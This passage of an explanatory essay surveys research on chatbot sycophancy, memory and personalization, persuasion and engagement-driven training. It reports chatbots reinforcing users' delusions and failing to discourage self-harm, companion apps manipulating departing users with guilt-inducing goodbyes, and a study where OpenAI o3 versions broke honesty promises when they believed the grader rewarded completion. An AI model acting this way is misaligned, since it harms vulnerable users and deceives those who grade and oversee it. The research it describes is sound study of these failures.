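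This is evidence of a loop, but it doesn't come from an experiment. If a conversation stays on one delusional subject for an hour, each side will seem to influence itself, whatever the true cause. The software that labelled each message also read the three before it, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were. The sample consists of people who had been harmed, so it can't show how often a loop starts and then dies out.

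Consistency with earlier replies can also protect a user. In a simulated conversation in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a model that had offered a delusional user help early on kept offering it as the delusion grew, and by the twelfth turn was urging the user to call emergency services. A developer can also supply the missing correction from outside. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), escalation was substantially weaker when the model's replies took account of a running score of the user's delusional language, even though the weights stayed the same.

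### Long conversations and newer models

Most multi-turn tests of sycophancy pressure the model and count how often it gives in. In one part of an earlier test, SYCON Bench, the user repeats the same objection word for word for five rounds. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this user never offers a good reason, so the test can't distinguish a model that sensibly holds its ground from one that would ignore a valid argument. *SPINE* (2026) makes the pressure more realistic, with up to 25 turns and challenges that respond to the model's last reply. But the gardener hardly argued, so a model could pass both tests and still encourage her. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) comes closer to her case by following a user whose beliefs worsen, including beliefs about the AI itself.

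*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) took 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply at each point. The user's next message always came from the original transcript, so a better reply couldn't change what the user said next. This makes the test less lifelike but easier to interpret, because every model receives the same text and the researchers can lengthen the history while keeping the weights and the final message the same.

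Lengthening the conversation history weakened the safeguards. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, which rose to 41.1 percent with 350 more earlier messages in the context. Longer histories contain more bad replies to imitate, so the researchers also estimated the effect of length separately from how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way. An extra 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points more delusional content, 6 points more romantic or companionable content, and 4 points less discouragement of harm. It had no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively helping with harm. Length therefore seems to weaken some safeguards more than others, and imitation doesn't explain the whole effect.

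OpenAI's newer models did better on the same excerpts. GPT-4o produced delusional content, such as claims to be conscious, in 50 percent of its replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 16 percent. Romantic or companionable content fell from 36 to 11 percent. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 25 percent in the original transcripts. But its rate of sycophancy, about 21 percent, had only returned to the level of GPT-4 Turbo, a model older than GPT-4o. Other companies' models were less consistent. Claude Opus 4.7 produced romantic or companionable content in 27 percent of its replies, compared with 14 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64 percent of its replies.

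In the original transcripts, 86 percent of the chatbot's replies contained delusional content, more than in any of the replays, even though most of the original replies also came from GPT-4o. One reason is that the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and generating a new reply with the same model will often give a better result. The replays also left out ChatGPT's instructions and memory, which may have made the original replies worse.

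GPT-5.4 did better than the model whose bad replies filled its context, even though those replies were presented as its own. A model that only continued the pattern would have done about as badly. Training can evidently make a model more likely to abandon a premise that earlier replies have accepted, but the results for longer histories suggest that the model becomes less likely to do so as the conversation goes on.

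## What memory and personalization add

A new chat normally undoes a long conversation's effect on a chatbot's replies, because the context starts nearly empty. Memory weakens this protection. If the gardener who believed in magnets returns a week later to a product with memory, the software may put a note about her discovery into the context before the model answers her first message. Although the weights haven't changed and the note is only a few words long, it can have more influence than the conversation it came from, partly because it omits so much of that conversation.

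### How a chat becomes a memory

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, break a memory system into three steps:

M = Extract(past chats)

R(q) = Retrieve(q, M)

reply = G(q, R(q))

The system keeps a store of memories, M. When the user makes a new request, q, the system fetches R(q) from the store, and the chatbot, G, now draws its reply from π_θ(reply | instructions, R(q), q).

The extraction is usually done by a language model, which reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT as an example of a product that can do this at every turn, and Claude as one that does it at the end of a session. From the gardener's chat, the model might write "User discovered that magnetized water makes plants grow taller" and "User plans to sell plant magnets". It might well omit that she had only four seedlings,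 or that her neighbour saw no difference with twenty.

The simplest memory store is a list of sentences, though some systems add dates or link the facts into a graph. Many assistants insert the whole list into every new chat. Others select only some memories. They either turn the request and each memory into embeddings, much as X does with users and posts, and keep the memories that are similar enough to the request, or have a second model choose. When the gardener asks how to grow bigger tomatoes, the software finds the note about magnets and places it among the chatbot's instructions, next to the name of her town. The two notes look equally factual there, although she reached her conclusion about magnets with the chatbot's help.

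### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's original memory works through a tool called "bio", which the model can call to save a sentence while answering a message. The same policy therefore produces both the replies and the memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) examined 2,050 of these saved entries. They came from 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had used their right of access under EU data protection law to get their ChatGPT histories and had donated them to research.

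The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found one in only 84 cases, or 4 percent. ChatGPT had written the other 96 percent without any request that the search could detect. A word search misses requests phrased in other ways, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result. OpenAI has since described the original feature as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, but much weaker cues were evidently enough in practice.

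About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data, and 35 percent of participants had health information in their saved memories, even though OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. About 52 percent of the entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. That category also includes less intimate wishes and plans, such as wanting to learn Spanish. Dash and colleagues judged that 84 percent of the entries had a direct basis in what the user had written, but such entries can still record a user's mistaken beliefs.

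Memory entries about a user's character could also make it easier for training to produce a chatbot that targets vulnerable people, as such notes did in experiments by Williams and colleagues. When few users are open to manipulation, a remark in a single chat will rarely be a strong enough clue to identify them, but a stored description of someone as dependent on the chatbot might be.

A second audit reached almost the same figure with a very different group. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Even with a search that covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, they found no detectable request for more than 95 percent of memory updates. The notes also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. For example, if a user mentions sleeping badly this week, the memory may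 say that they have insomnia.

Both audits describe a product that OpenAI has since largely rebuilt. In June 2026 it began rolling out a version in which a background process called dreaming builds the whole memory from many chats. ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile instead of a list, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Success at recalling facts rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 82.8 percent with the new one. Users can correct a summary of the profile and sometimes see which sources contributed to a reply. But OpenAI warns on its help page that the summary can omit details that memory uses, and that the listed sources may not include everything that shaped the reply. Users can switch back to the older list where that option is available.

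The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't describe the current system, which normally writes to memory without a request. An outside audit would also be harder now, because software keeps rewriting the profile from hundreds of chats, and auditors can no longer match each entry to the message that triggered it, as Dash and colleagues could.

### Switching the memories off

To isolate the effect of memories on replies, researchers have to keep the model and the question the same and change only the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues did this with 18 models. Their test includes 200 questions that call for an objective answer, each paired with 4 to 16 invented memories, some of which reveal a belief or self-image relevant to the question. Another model judged whether each reply deferred to that belief or self-image. When one deferential reply in three attempts counted as a failure, the median failure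 rate was about 98 percent. With a single attempt, it was about 87 percent. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, at 59 percent with three attempts and 36 percent with one.

These rates don't show how often memory misleads real users, because the researchers used software to search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. Their controls are more informative. When five of the models answered the same 200 questions without memories, the average failure rate was about 30 percent. Some of those failures may be scoring errors, because the judge was shown the memories in both conditions and could mistake an ordinary reply for agreement with a belief the model had never been shown.

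In another control, models answered 50 of the questions with memories that belonged to a different invented user. Failure rates, which had ranged from 59 to 100 percent depending on the model, fell to between 6 and 42 percent. Jain and colleagues' study of students left open how much of the effect came from instructions, because its memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize that the full conversations lacked. PersistBench kept the instructions the same while changing the memories, so most of the extra sycophancy must have come from the memories' contents.

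Retrieving fewer memories reduces sycophancy but also excludes helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for adding a memory to the context, the average rate of sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent, but the rate of failing to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having a second model pick the relevant memories hardly reduced sycophancy, presumably because the memories that cause it can be relevant, as a belief about magnets is to a question about plants. A newer method, *Memadapter* (2026), substantially reduced sycophancy on the same questions with every memory system tested, though its effect on the use of helpful memories varied by system.

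### Notes compared with the conversations they came from

A system could also give the model the full conversation instead of a note. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called MIST to compare the two. They generated short conversations in which a user voices a plausible misconception, then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The model received either the whole conversation or the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly without any context but answered with the user's wrong answer when given the conversation or memories.

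| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

For the moral dilemmas, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories, or about 47 tokens, but these changed the model's responses far more than the complete conversation did.

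Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which keeps the user's claim and drops the chatbot's objections. Results from different versions of the conversations support this. On the moral dilemmas, the sycophancy rate with Zep was 24.8 percent when the chatbot had supported the user's mistake and 15.7 percent when it had criticized the mistake. With Mem0 the rate barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 percent, but it fell to 6.9 percent when the user also admitted the mistake. The gardener's memory would therefore improve a great deal if she said she had been wrong, but perhaps not at all if only the chatbot said so.

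The wording used to introduce the memories also increased sycophancy. Replacing the conversation with extracted memories multiplied it by an average of 2.38 on the science questions and 1.55 on the moral ones. Changing only the prompt that introduced the material multiplied it by 1.84 and 1.31, respectively. Presenting the memories as things known about the user may make the model more likely to defer to them.

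Memory had an equally strong effect when the user had been right and the model initially wrong. In those cases, the model switched to the correct answer in 72 to 87 percent of moral dilemmas and around 40 percent of science questions. The memory systems made the model follow the user's recorded view whether or not it was correct.

Keeping the full conversation in context can also do harm. Xiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, objective questions after dialogues containing a misleading memory. Its sycophancy rate was 27 percent without the dialogue and 45 percent with all of it in context. Stronger models are probably better at noticing a correction in a long transcript. In real products, though, the usual alternative to memory is an empty context, because a chatbot can't process two years of chats before every reply. Compared with an empty context, both notes and transcripts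 can do harm.

### Agents that keep their own notes

In these tests the researchers supplied the memories or the conversations behind them. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let agents, which are chatbots that can use tools and keep files, decide what to write down. A user presented a doubtful claim in a first chat of five messages. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the agent's files, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

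In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent recorded this as the user's preference. In the next chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client and didn't mention the method, but the agent still recommended it for every item the client owned.

Across 16 models and two agent programs, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent of runs where it hadn't. The difference probably exaggerates the effect of saving, because an agent that accepts a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Better evidence that the saved notes caused some of the failures comes from a test on one model, MiniMax-M3. When the researchers gave it a strong instruction against saving, its failure rate fell to the level of runs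 without a saved note.

In 38.8 percent of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a fixed rule. Something similar happened in the gardener's first chat, where a guess came to be treated as a fact within two messages, but here the error stays in the note after the chat closes.

Newer models failed much less often. In one of the two programs, the average failure rate was 71 percent for GPT-5.5 and 15 percent for GPT-6-Sol. A saved note still more than doubled the newer generation's failure rate, so training reduced the problem without removing the effect of memory.

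### Whether memory has a broad effect

OpenAI has described a milder effect than these results suggest. In its account of the GPT-4o update, it wrote that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It published no figures and wrote this only a few weeks after dreaming began, before it had a release test for sycophancy, so it may not have looked thoroughly for a broader effect.

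Still, OpenAI and the benchmark results could both be right. Suppose one request in a hundred touches on a mistaken belief stored in memory, and memory raises sycophancy in those cases from 30 to 90 percent. The overall rate would rise by 0.6 percentage points, which a company could easily miss in an average over all conversations. Most requests are for things like recipes and computer code, where stored notes, such as that the user is vegetarian, do only good. The harm would fall on people who keep returning to one false idea, and they would meet it in nearly every chat.

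The main reason to suspect a somewhat broader effect is the student study, where memory profiles made most of the models more sycophantic even though the requests for advice were not chosen to clash with anyone's memories. But what a model does with its memories depends heavily on its training. In PersistBench, with identical memories and one attempt per question, GPT-5.2 failed 36 percent of the time and Grok 4 failed 99 percent.

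### Tailoring and persuasion

The best measurements of what tailoring adds to general training come from research on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

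Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 percent) more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
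| Further training on 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant |
| A scorer that picks each reply, with open models | +2.32 |
| A scorer that picks each reply, with commercial models | +0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |

The scorer was a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, given the dialogue so far. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Hackenburg and colleagues classify this as post-training, but the chatbot's weights stayed fixed. The scoring happened while the chatbot was in use, like the re-ranking in Chai's companion app, but it selected for persuasion instead of engagement. Selecting replies this way raised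 the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

Facts, or at least statements that sound like facts, seem to explain much of the persuasion. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

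Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such details along with demographic and political information, and gave the scorer the same information. The average gain was 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three added more than 1 point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart, about eight times the average gain from personalizing.

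This estimate is careful but fairly narrow. Even without personal information in advance, a chatbot could respond to whatever the participant said over seven turns, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to that, not the value of responding to the person in the first place. A short questionnaire also differs from a memory built from two years of private conversation. Tailoring may affect political opinions quite differently from loneliness or a habit of returning every evening.

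### Why other studies found more

The best-known larger figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as demographic details. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81 percent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person. This figure therefore combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person.

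To isolate the effect of tailoring, the experiment compared GPT-4 with personal facts about participants to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer significant. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, with an interval from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase. With so few people in each condition, the experiment can't rule out either a large benefit from tailoring or none.

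Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found a clearer advantage. Across seven smaller studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages it hadn't matched. These were single messages, so the non-personalized version had no chance to adapt through conversation. The profiles also covered traits such as personality, which may be more useful to a persuader than age or party. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their own earlier finding that demographic tailoring didn't help might be a lower limit on what AI can do.

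The measured effect of personalization also depends on the comparison group. In experiments on charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while messages tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both. A researcher who compares well-matched messages with badly matched ones will therefore find a bigger effect than one who compares them with generic ones. The same result suggests that an outdated memory could make a chatbot less persuasive than no memory.

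Memory may matter more for how people feel about a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues in which some participants used a chatbot that could read their previous chats. Those participants were more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool, and to think that AI is conscious. A nine-minute persuasion experiment would miss an effect like that, and the effect seems at least as relevant to whether people keep coming back.

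### Training the memory on return visits

So far, memory has only informed replies. A company could also train the software that writes or retrieves memories, rewarding it when the user returns the next day. Suppose the gardener comes back on 40 percent of days when her chatbot brings up the magnets and on 30 percent of days when it doesn't. A retriever trained on return visits would learn to bring up the magnets, whether or not they were relevant to her question. Even if the chatbot's weights stayed the same, the memory system would select notes for their effect on engagement.

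There is no public evidence that any large assistant does this. OpenAI's description of its 2026 system lists three aims for memory: carrying useful facts forward, following the user's preferences, and staying up to date. OpenAI tests whether replies use the right information, and doesn't mention return visits. Users can mark a source as relevant or not relevant. These marks would be well suited to training retrieval, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses them that way.

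Assistants that contact the user first would make this kind of training easier. Each unrequested message has a clear result, because the user either opens it or doesn't, and the software has to pick something from memory to write about. OpenAI's memory settings for ChatGPT include an option for Pulse, which prepares updates without waiting for a question. So memory already supplies material for at least one proactive feature, though that material may be chosen only for its usefulness.

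### Weights for one user

A company could also train separate weights for each person. Storing a full copy of a large model for every user would be very expensive, but a common technique keeps the shared weights θ fixed and trains a small addition, δ_u, for each user u. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. An addition made by multiplying a 4,096 × 8 matrix by an 8 × 4,096 matrix needs only 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The policy for user u would be π with weights θ + δ_u, and training would raise the average reward over only that user's conversations.

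Training separate weights for each user would remove an obstacle to targeting. A shared model can target gameable users only if it has some clue that it is talking to one, but a model trained only on a gameable user's ratings would favour harmful replies from the start.

A company that trained weights for individual users would have few ratings to work with. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to one reply in a thousand. At that rate, someone who sends 20 messages a day would give about seven hearts in a year. Signs of engagement are much more plentiful, because the company can see whether the user answered each reply. It would therefore be tempted to train on engagement even if it would rather use approval.

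Feeds already do something similar, since X's Phoenix stores some learned numbers for each user. The sources of ChatGPT personalization on OpenAI's help page all add text to the context, and the page doesn't describe weights for individual users. The personalized models in the persuasion experiments used the same weights for every participant and received each participant's details as input.

### Training that continues during use

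Continual training on live use is the only one of these steps that companies have clearly deployed in a language model product. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems which keep receiving a reward signal after release should never stop learning, and Cursor Tab is one of their main examples. Tab suggests code as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor collects reactions to these suggestions, updates the weights and releases the new version within one and a half to two hours, compared with five hours for its Composer model.

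The cycle is short because the training method, a policy gradient, makes rewarded actions more probable and needs actions that the current weights produced. Users' reactions to an old version therefore quickly become less useful for training. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Training on users' clicks made this product interrupt people less, presumably because unwanted suggestions counted against it.

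Tab's fast training is still population-level optimization because all users share the updated weights, as they do with Composer. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so a programmer who makes 500 of them contributes one part in 67,000 of the data. The programmer may get new weights during an afternoon's work, but other people's reactions will have determined nearly all of the change.

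The reward also covers only one suggestion at a time, so training does not reward the model for changing a programmer's habits to make later suggestions succeed. But Behdin and colleagues point out that what a recommender repeatedly shows users changes their preferences, which they give as one reason to keep training it. For a chatbot, this is also a reason for caution, because if flattery gradually makes users want more of it, a model that retrains every two hours will adapt to their new taste within the day, and its rising approval rate will look like an improvement.

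## Whether a chatbot pursues engagement while it talks

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what it takes for a system to pursue an outcome, and whether the products described so far do so depends on which account is used.

### Selection, control and agency

In the essay *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski splits optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries out explicit options, scores each one and keeps the best. Training works this way, and a bad option does little harm because only the final result counts. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. It reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and each adjustment changes what it can do next. A controller doesn't need a target written down inside it; plants, for example, achieve complicated things without one.

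Demski places a bottle cap at the bottom of the scale because it keeps water in but doesn't sense or adjust anything. A chess program is near the top because it steers a game by searching through possible moves, so it is a controller with a selection process inside it. The boundary between selection and control is loose, and Demski suggests that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two types of system.

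*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a system an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would lie in the same place if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price on learning that customers had become more sensitive to it.

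Kenton and colleagues' thermostat example is the most relevant to chatbots. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so they don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy, once frozen, generally won't adapt.

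*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related test for which effects of an action are intended. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect. Similarly, a chatbot that answers "goodbye" with a guilt-inducing plea intends to keep the user only if it would have no reason to make the plea were the user certain to stay.

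### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies both accounts to four kinds of product, leaving out retraining.

| System | Does it compare explicit options by predicted engagement? | Does it steer by the user's reactions? | Would it adapt if its actions began to have different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranker such as X's | Yes, among thousands of posts | Yes, from one ranking to the next | Only as far as the user's recent history reveals the change |
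| Chatbot that re-ranks its replies for engagement | Yes, among a few replies | Yes, because the scorer reads the conversation | Mostly not |
| Ordinary assistant | Not as far as anyone has shown | Yes, but toward an unknown target | Possibly, if the context reveals the change |
| Assistant with memory | It may rank notes, but by relevance as far as anyone knows | Yes, across conversations too | Possibly, and it has more chances to notice |

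The two accounts disagree most about the re-ranking chatbot. Suppose its scorer was trained on last year's records, when cliffhangers kept people talking, but users have since grown so tired of them that they close the app. The chatbot will probably keep choosing cliffhangers. Demski's account still counts this as selecting for engagement, because the chatbot compares replies by an engagement score. Under Kenton and colleagues' account, the chatbot alone is not an agent because, like the thermostat connected to the wrong machine, it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If the company keeps retraining the scorer on new records, the cliffhangers will disappear, so the chatbot and its training process together count as an agent.

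Kenton and colleagues used the same reasoning against an earlier proposal for making recommenders safe. The proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender that training produced. The recommender could therefore still influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

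An ordinary assistant has no engagement score, but its replies respond to what the user writes, and they may serve some target that nobody wrote down. Memory gives the assistant more information it could use to pursue such a target. If the product dates its notes, they could show the model that a user stayed away for three weeks after being contradicted. It is unknown whether any assistant uses its notes for this purpose.

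### Telling a frozen model that the effects have changed

The claim that frozen policies don't adapt is less convincing for language models than for thermostats. Kenton and colleagues remark that people clearly count as agents, and that it is easy to inform people about changed consequences because they understand language, as language models also do. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies Ward and colleagues' test to an example in which a user tells GPT-4 that they are having a heart attack, and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4, with the same weights, changes its advice when the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, then by this test it intended to get the user to call one.

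A defender of the original verdict can answer that the policy hasn't adapted, because the function π_θ always contained both pieces of advice and the user's extra sentence only selected one. Kenton and colleagues do distinguish changes that a system learns of before its policy is fixed from changes that come afterwards, and a message in the middle of a chat looks like the second kind. But the same reasoning could exclude people, whom the definition is supposed to include, since a person who hears some news and acts on it could also be following a fixed rule for turning news into action. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision can depend on the variables chosen to model a system.

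I think the objection succeeds, because frozen weights don't rule out the pursuit of a goal within a conversation. But the ambulance example concerns a different goal, so it doesn't show that a chatbot pursues engagement. A model that adapts its medical advice to the patient's situation may have no goal of keeping anyone chatting.

### What training can and cannot tell apart

Training rewards replies, and nothing in the calculation inspects the reasons for them. Suppose a companion chatbot has learned to answer goodbyes with "You're leaving already?" It may have a simple habit that links goodbyes to pleas. It may be trying to please the user, to keep the user talking, or to get a high score from whatever is grading it. If all of these would have produced the same replies throughout training, they would have earned the same reward, and the training record is no help in choosing between them:

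odds of goal over habit, after = odds before × P(record | goal) / P(record | habit)

When both explanations predict the record equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Training does distinguish between explanations that predict different scores. For instance, Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions said needless goodbyes, which counts against the idea that training had given it a goal of prolonging conversations. A model that cared about how long people stayed would also have had no advantage if neither the reward nor the choice of which model to release depended on it.

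One argument that a chatbot resists goodbyes out of habit, rather than to keep the user engaged, is that a habit requires less of the model. Fiction and online role-play contain many lovers and friends who can't bear a goodbye, and a model can imitate them once it recognizes the situation. To pursue engagement as a goal, it would also have to predict whether the user will stay and choose its words accordingly. Training that scores replies one at a time for warmth doesn't reward that extra prediction.

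Training on session length could reward a chatbot for pursuing engagement while it talks. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of users, and each kind stays 60 percent of the time after the tactic that suits it and 20 percent of the time after any other. A chatbot that always uses the same tactic keeps 33 percent of users on average, and one that fits the tactic to the user keeps 60 percent, so training would strongly favour the second. But a chatbot with three habits, each triggered by a different kind of user, also keeps 60 percent. To find out whether the model had learned a goal or just a longer list of habits, researchers would have to test it on a fourth kind of user that never appeared in training.

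A model might also act on what it knows about its own training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received reinforcement learning for ability but no safety training. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, so this sensitivity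 to the grader had grown during training.

These results show that reinforcement learning can produce a policy that depends on beliefs about what earns reward. A chatbot could in principle pursue users' return visits because it believed they earn reward, since public texts describe how companies compare versions before a release. But a chat about someone's breakup lacks the obvious grader that a coding task has. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may use rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Reward-seeking could also make a chatbot less clingy if it believed that graders penalize clinging.

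### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The best-known evidence that chatbots try to keep users from leaving comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers studied goodbyes because they are a very clear sign that the user wants to leave, as De Freitas explained to Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. Users said goodbye in 23 percent of conversations with the old chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12 percent of conversations in two newer datasets.

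The researchers audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then said it was leaving. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app, and two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

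To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with a plain farewell or with one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or keep chatting. The table compares how often each tactic occurred in the audit with how many further messages people sent in the experiment. (A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3 percent of manipulative replies and wasn't in the experiment. Some replies used more than one tactic.)

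| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 |
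| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a plain farewell did. The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept them for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 for the plain farewell. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

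A chatbot that pleads with a departing user to stay could be pursuing a goal or repeating a habit. The plea comes just as the user is about to leave and does delay them, which is consistent with a goal, but the word "goodbye" is enough to trigger it, which is equally consistent with a habit. De Freitas and colleagues name optimization of the model, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, without settling on one.

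Some details of the results favour habit over the pursuit of engagement as the explanation. The two most common tactics in the audit were the two least effective in the experiment, and the most effective one, the hint, was fairly rare. Even if the apps are designed more for return visits than for a few extra messages, that wouldn't explain one of the two common tactics, implying that the chatbot would suffer. In a fourth study, where people read a short exchange and rated it, this tactic raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the hint had no significant effect. A chatbot that chose its farewells to increase either kind of engagement should have used more hints and fewer appeals to its own suffering. However, the experiments tested only one wording per tactic on paid participants, and a possessive character in a real app may suit the people who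 chose it.

Chai's result suggests the same thing. Of the five apps, Chai is the one whose developers publicly reported, in 2023, choosing replies by predicted engagement, yet its companions were the least clingy. Whether Chai still did this in 2025 isn't public, so the comparison is only suggestive. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters from those on display. If users prefer clingy characters, popularity alone would bring those characters to the top of the screen, even if no chatbot was working out how to keep users.

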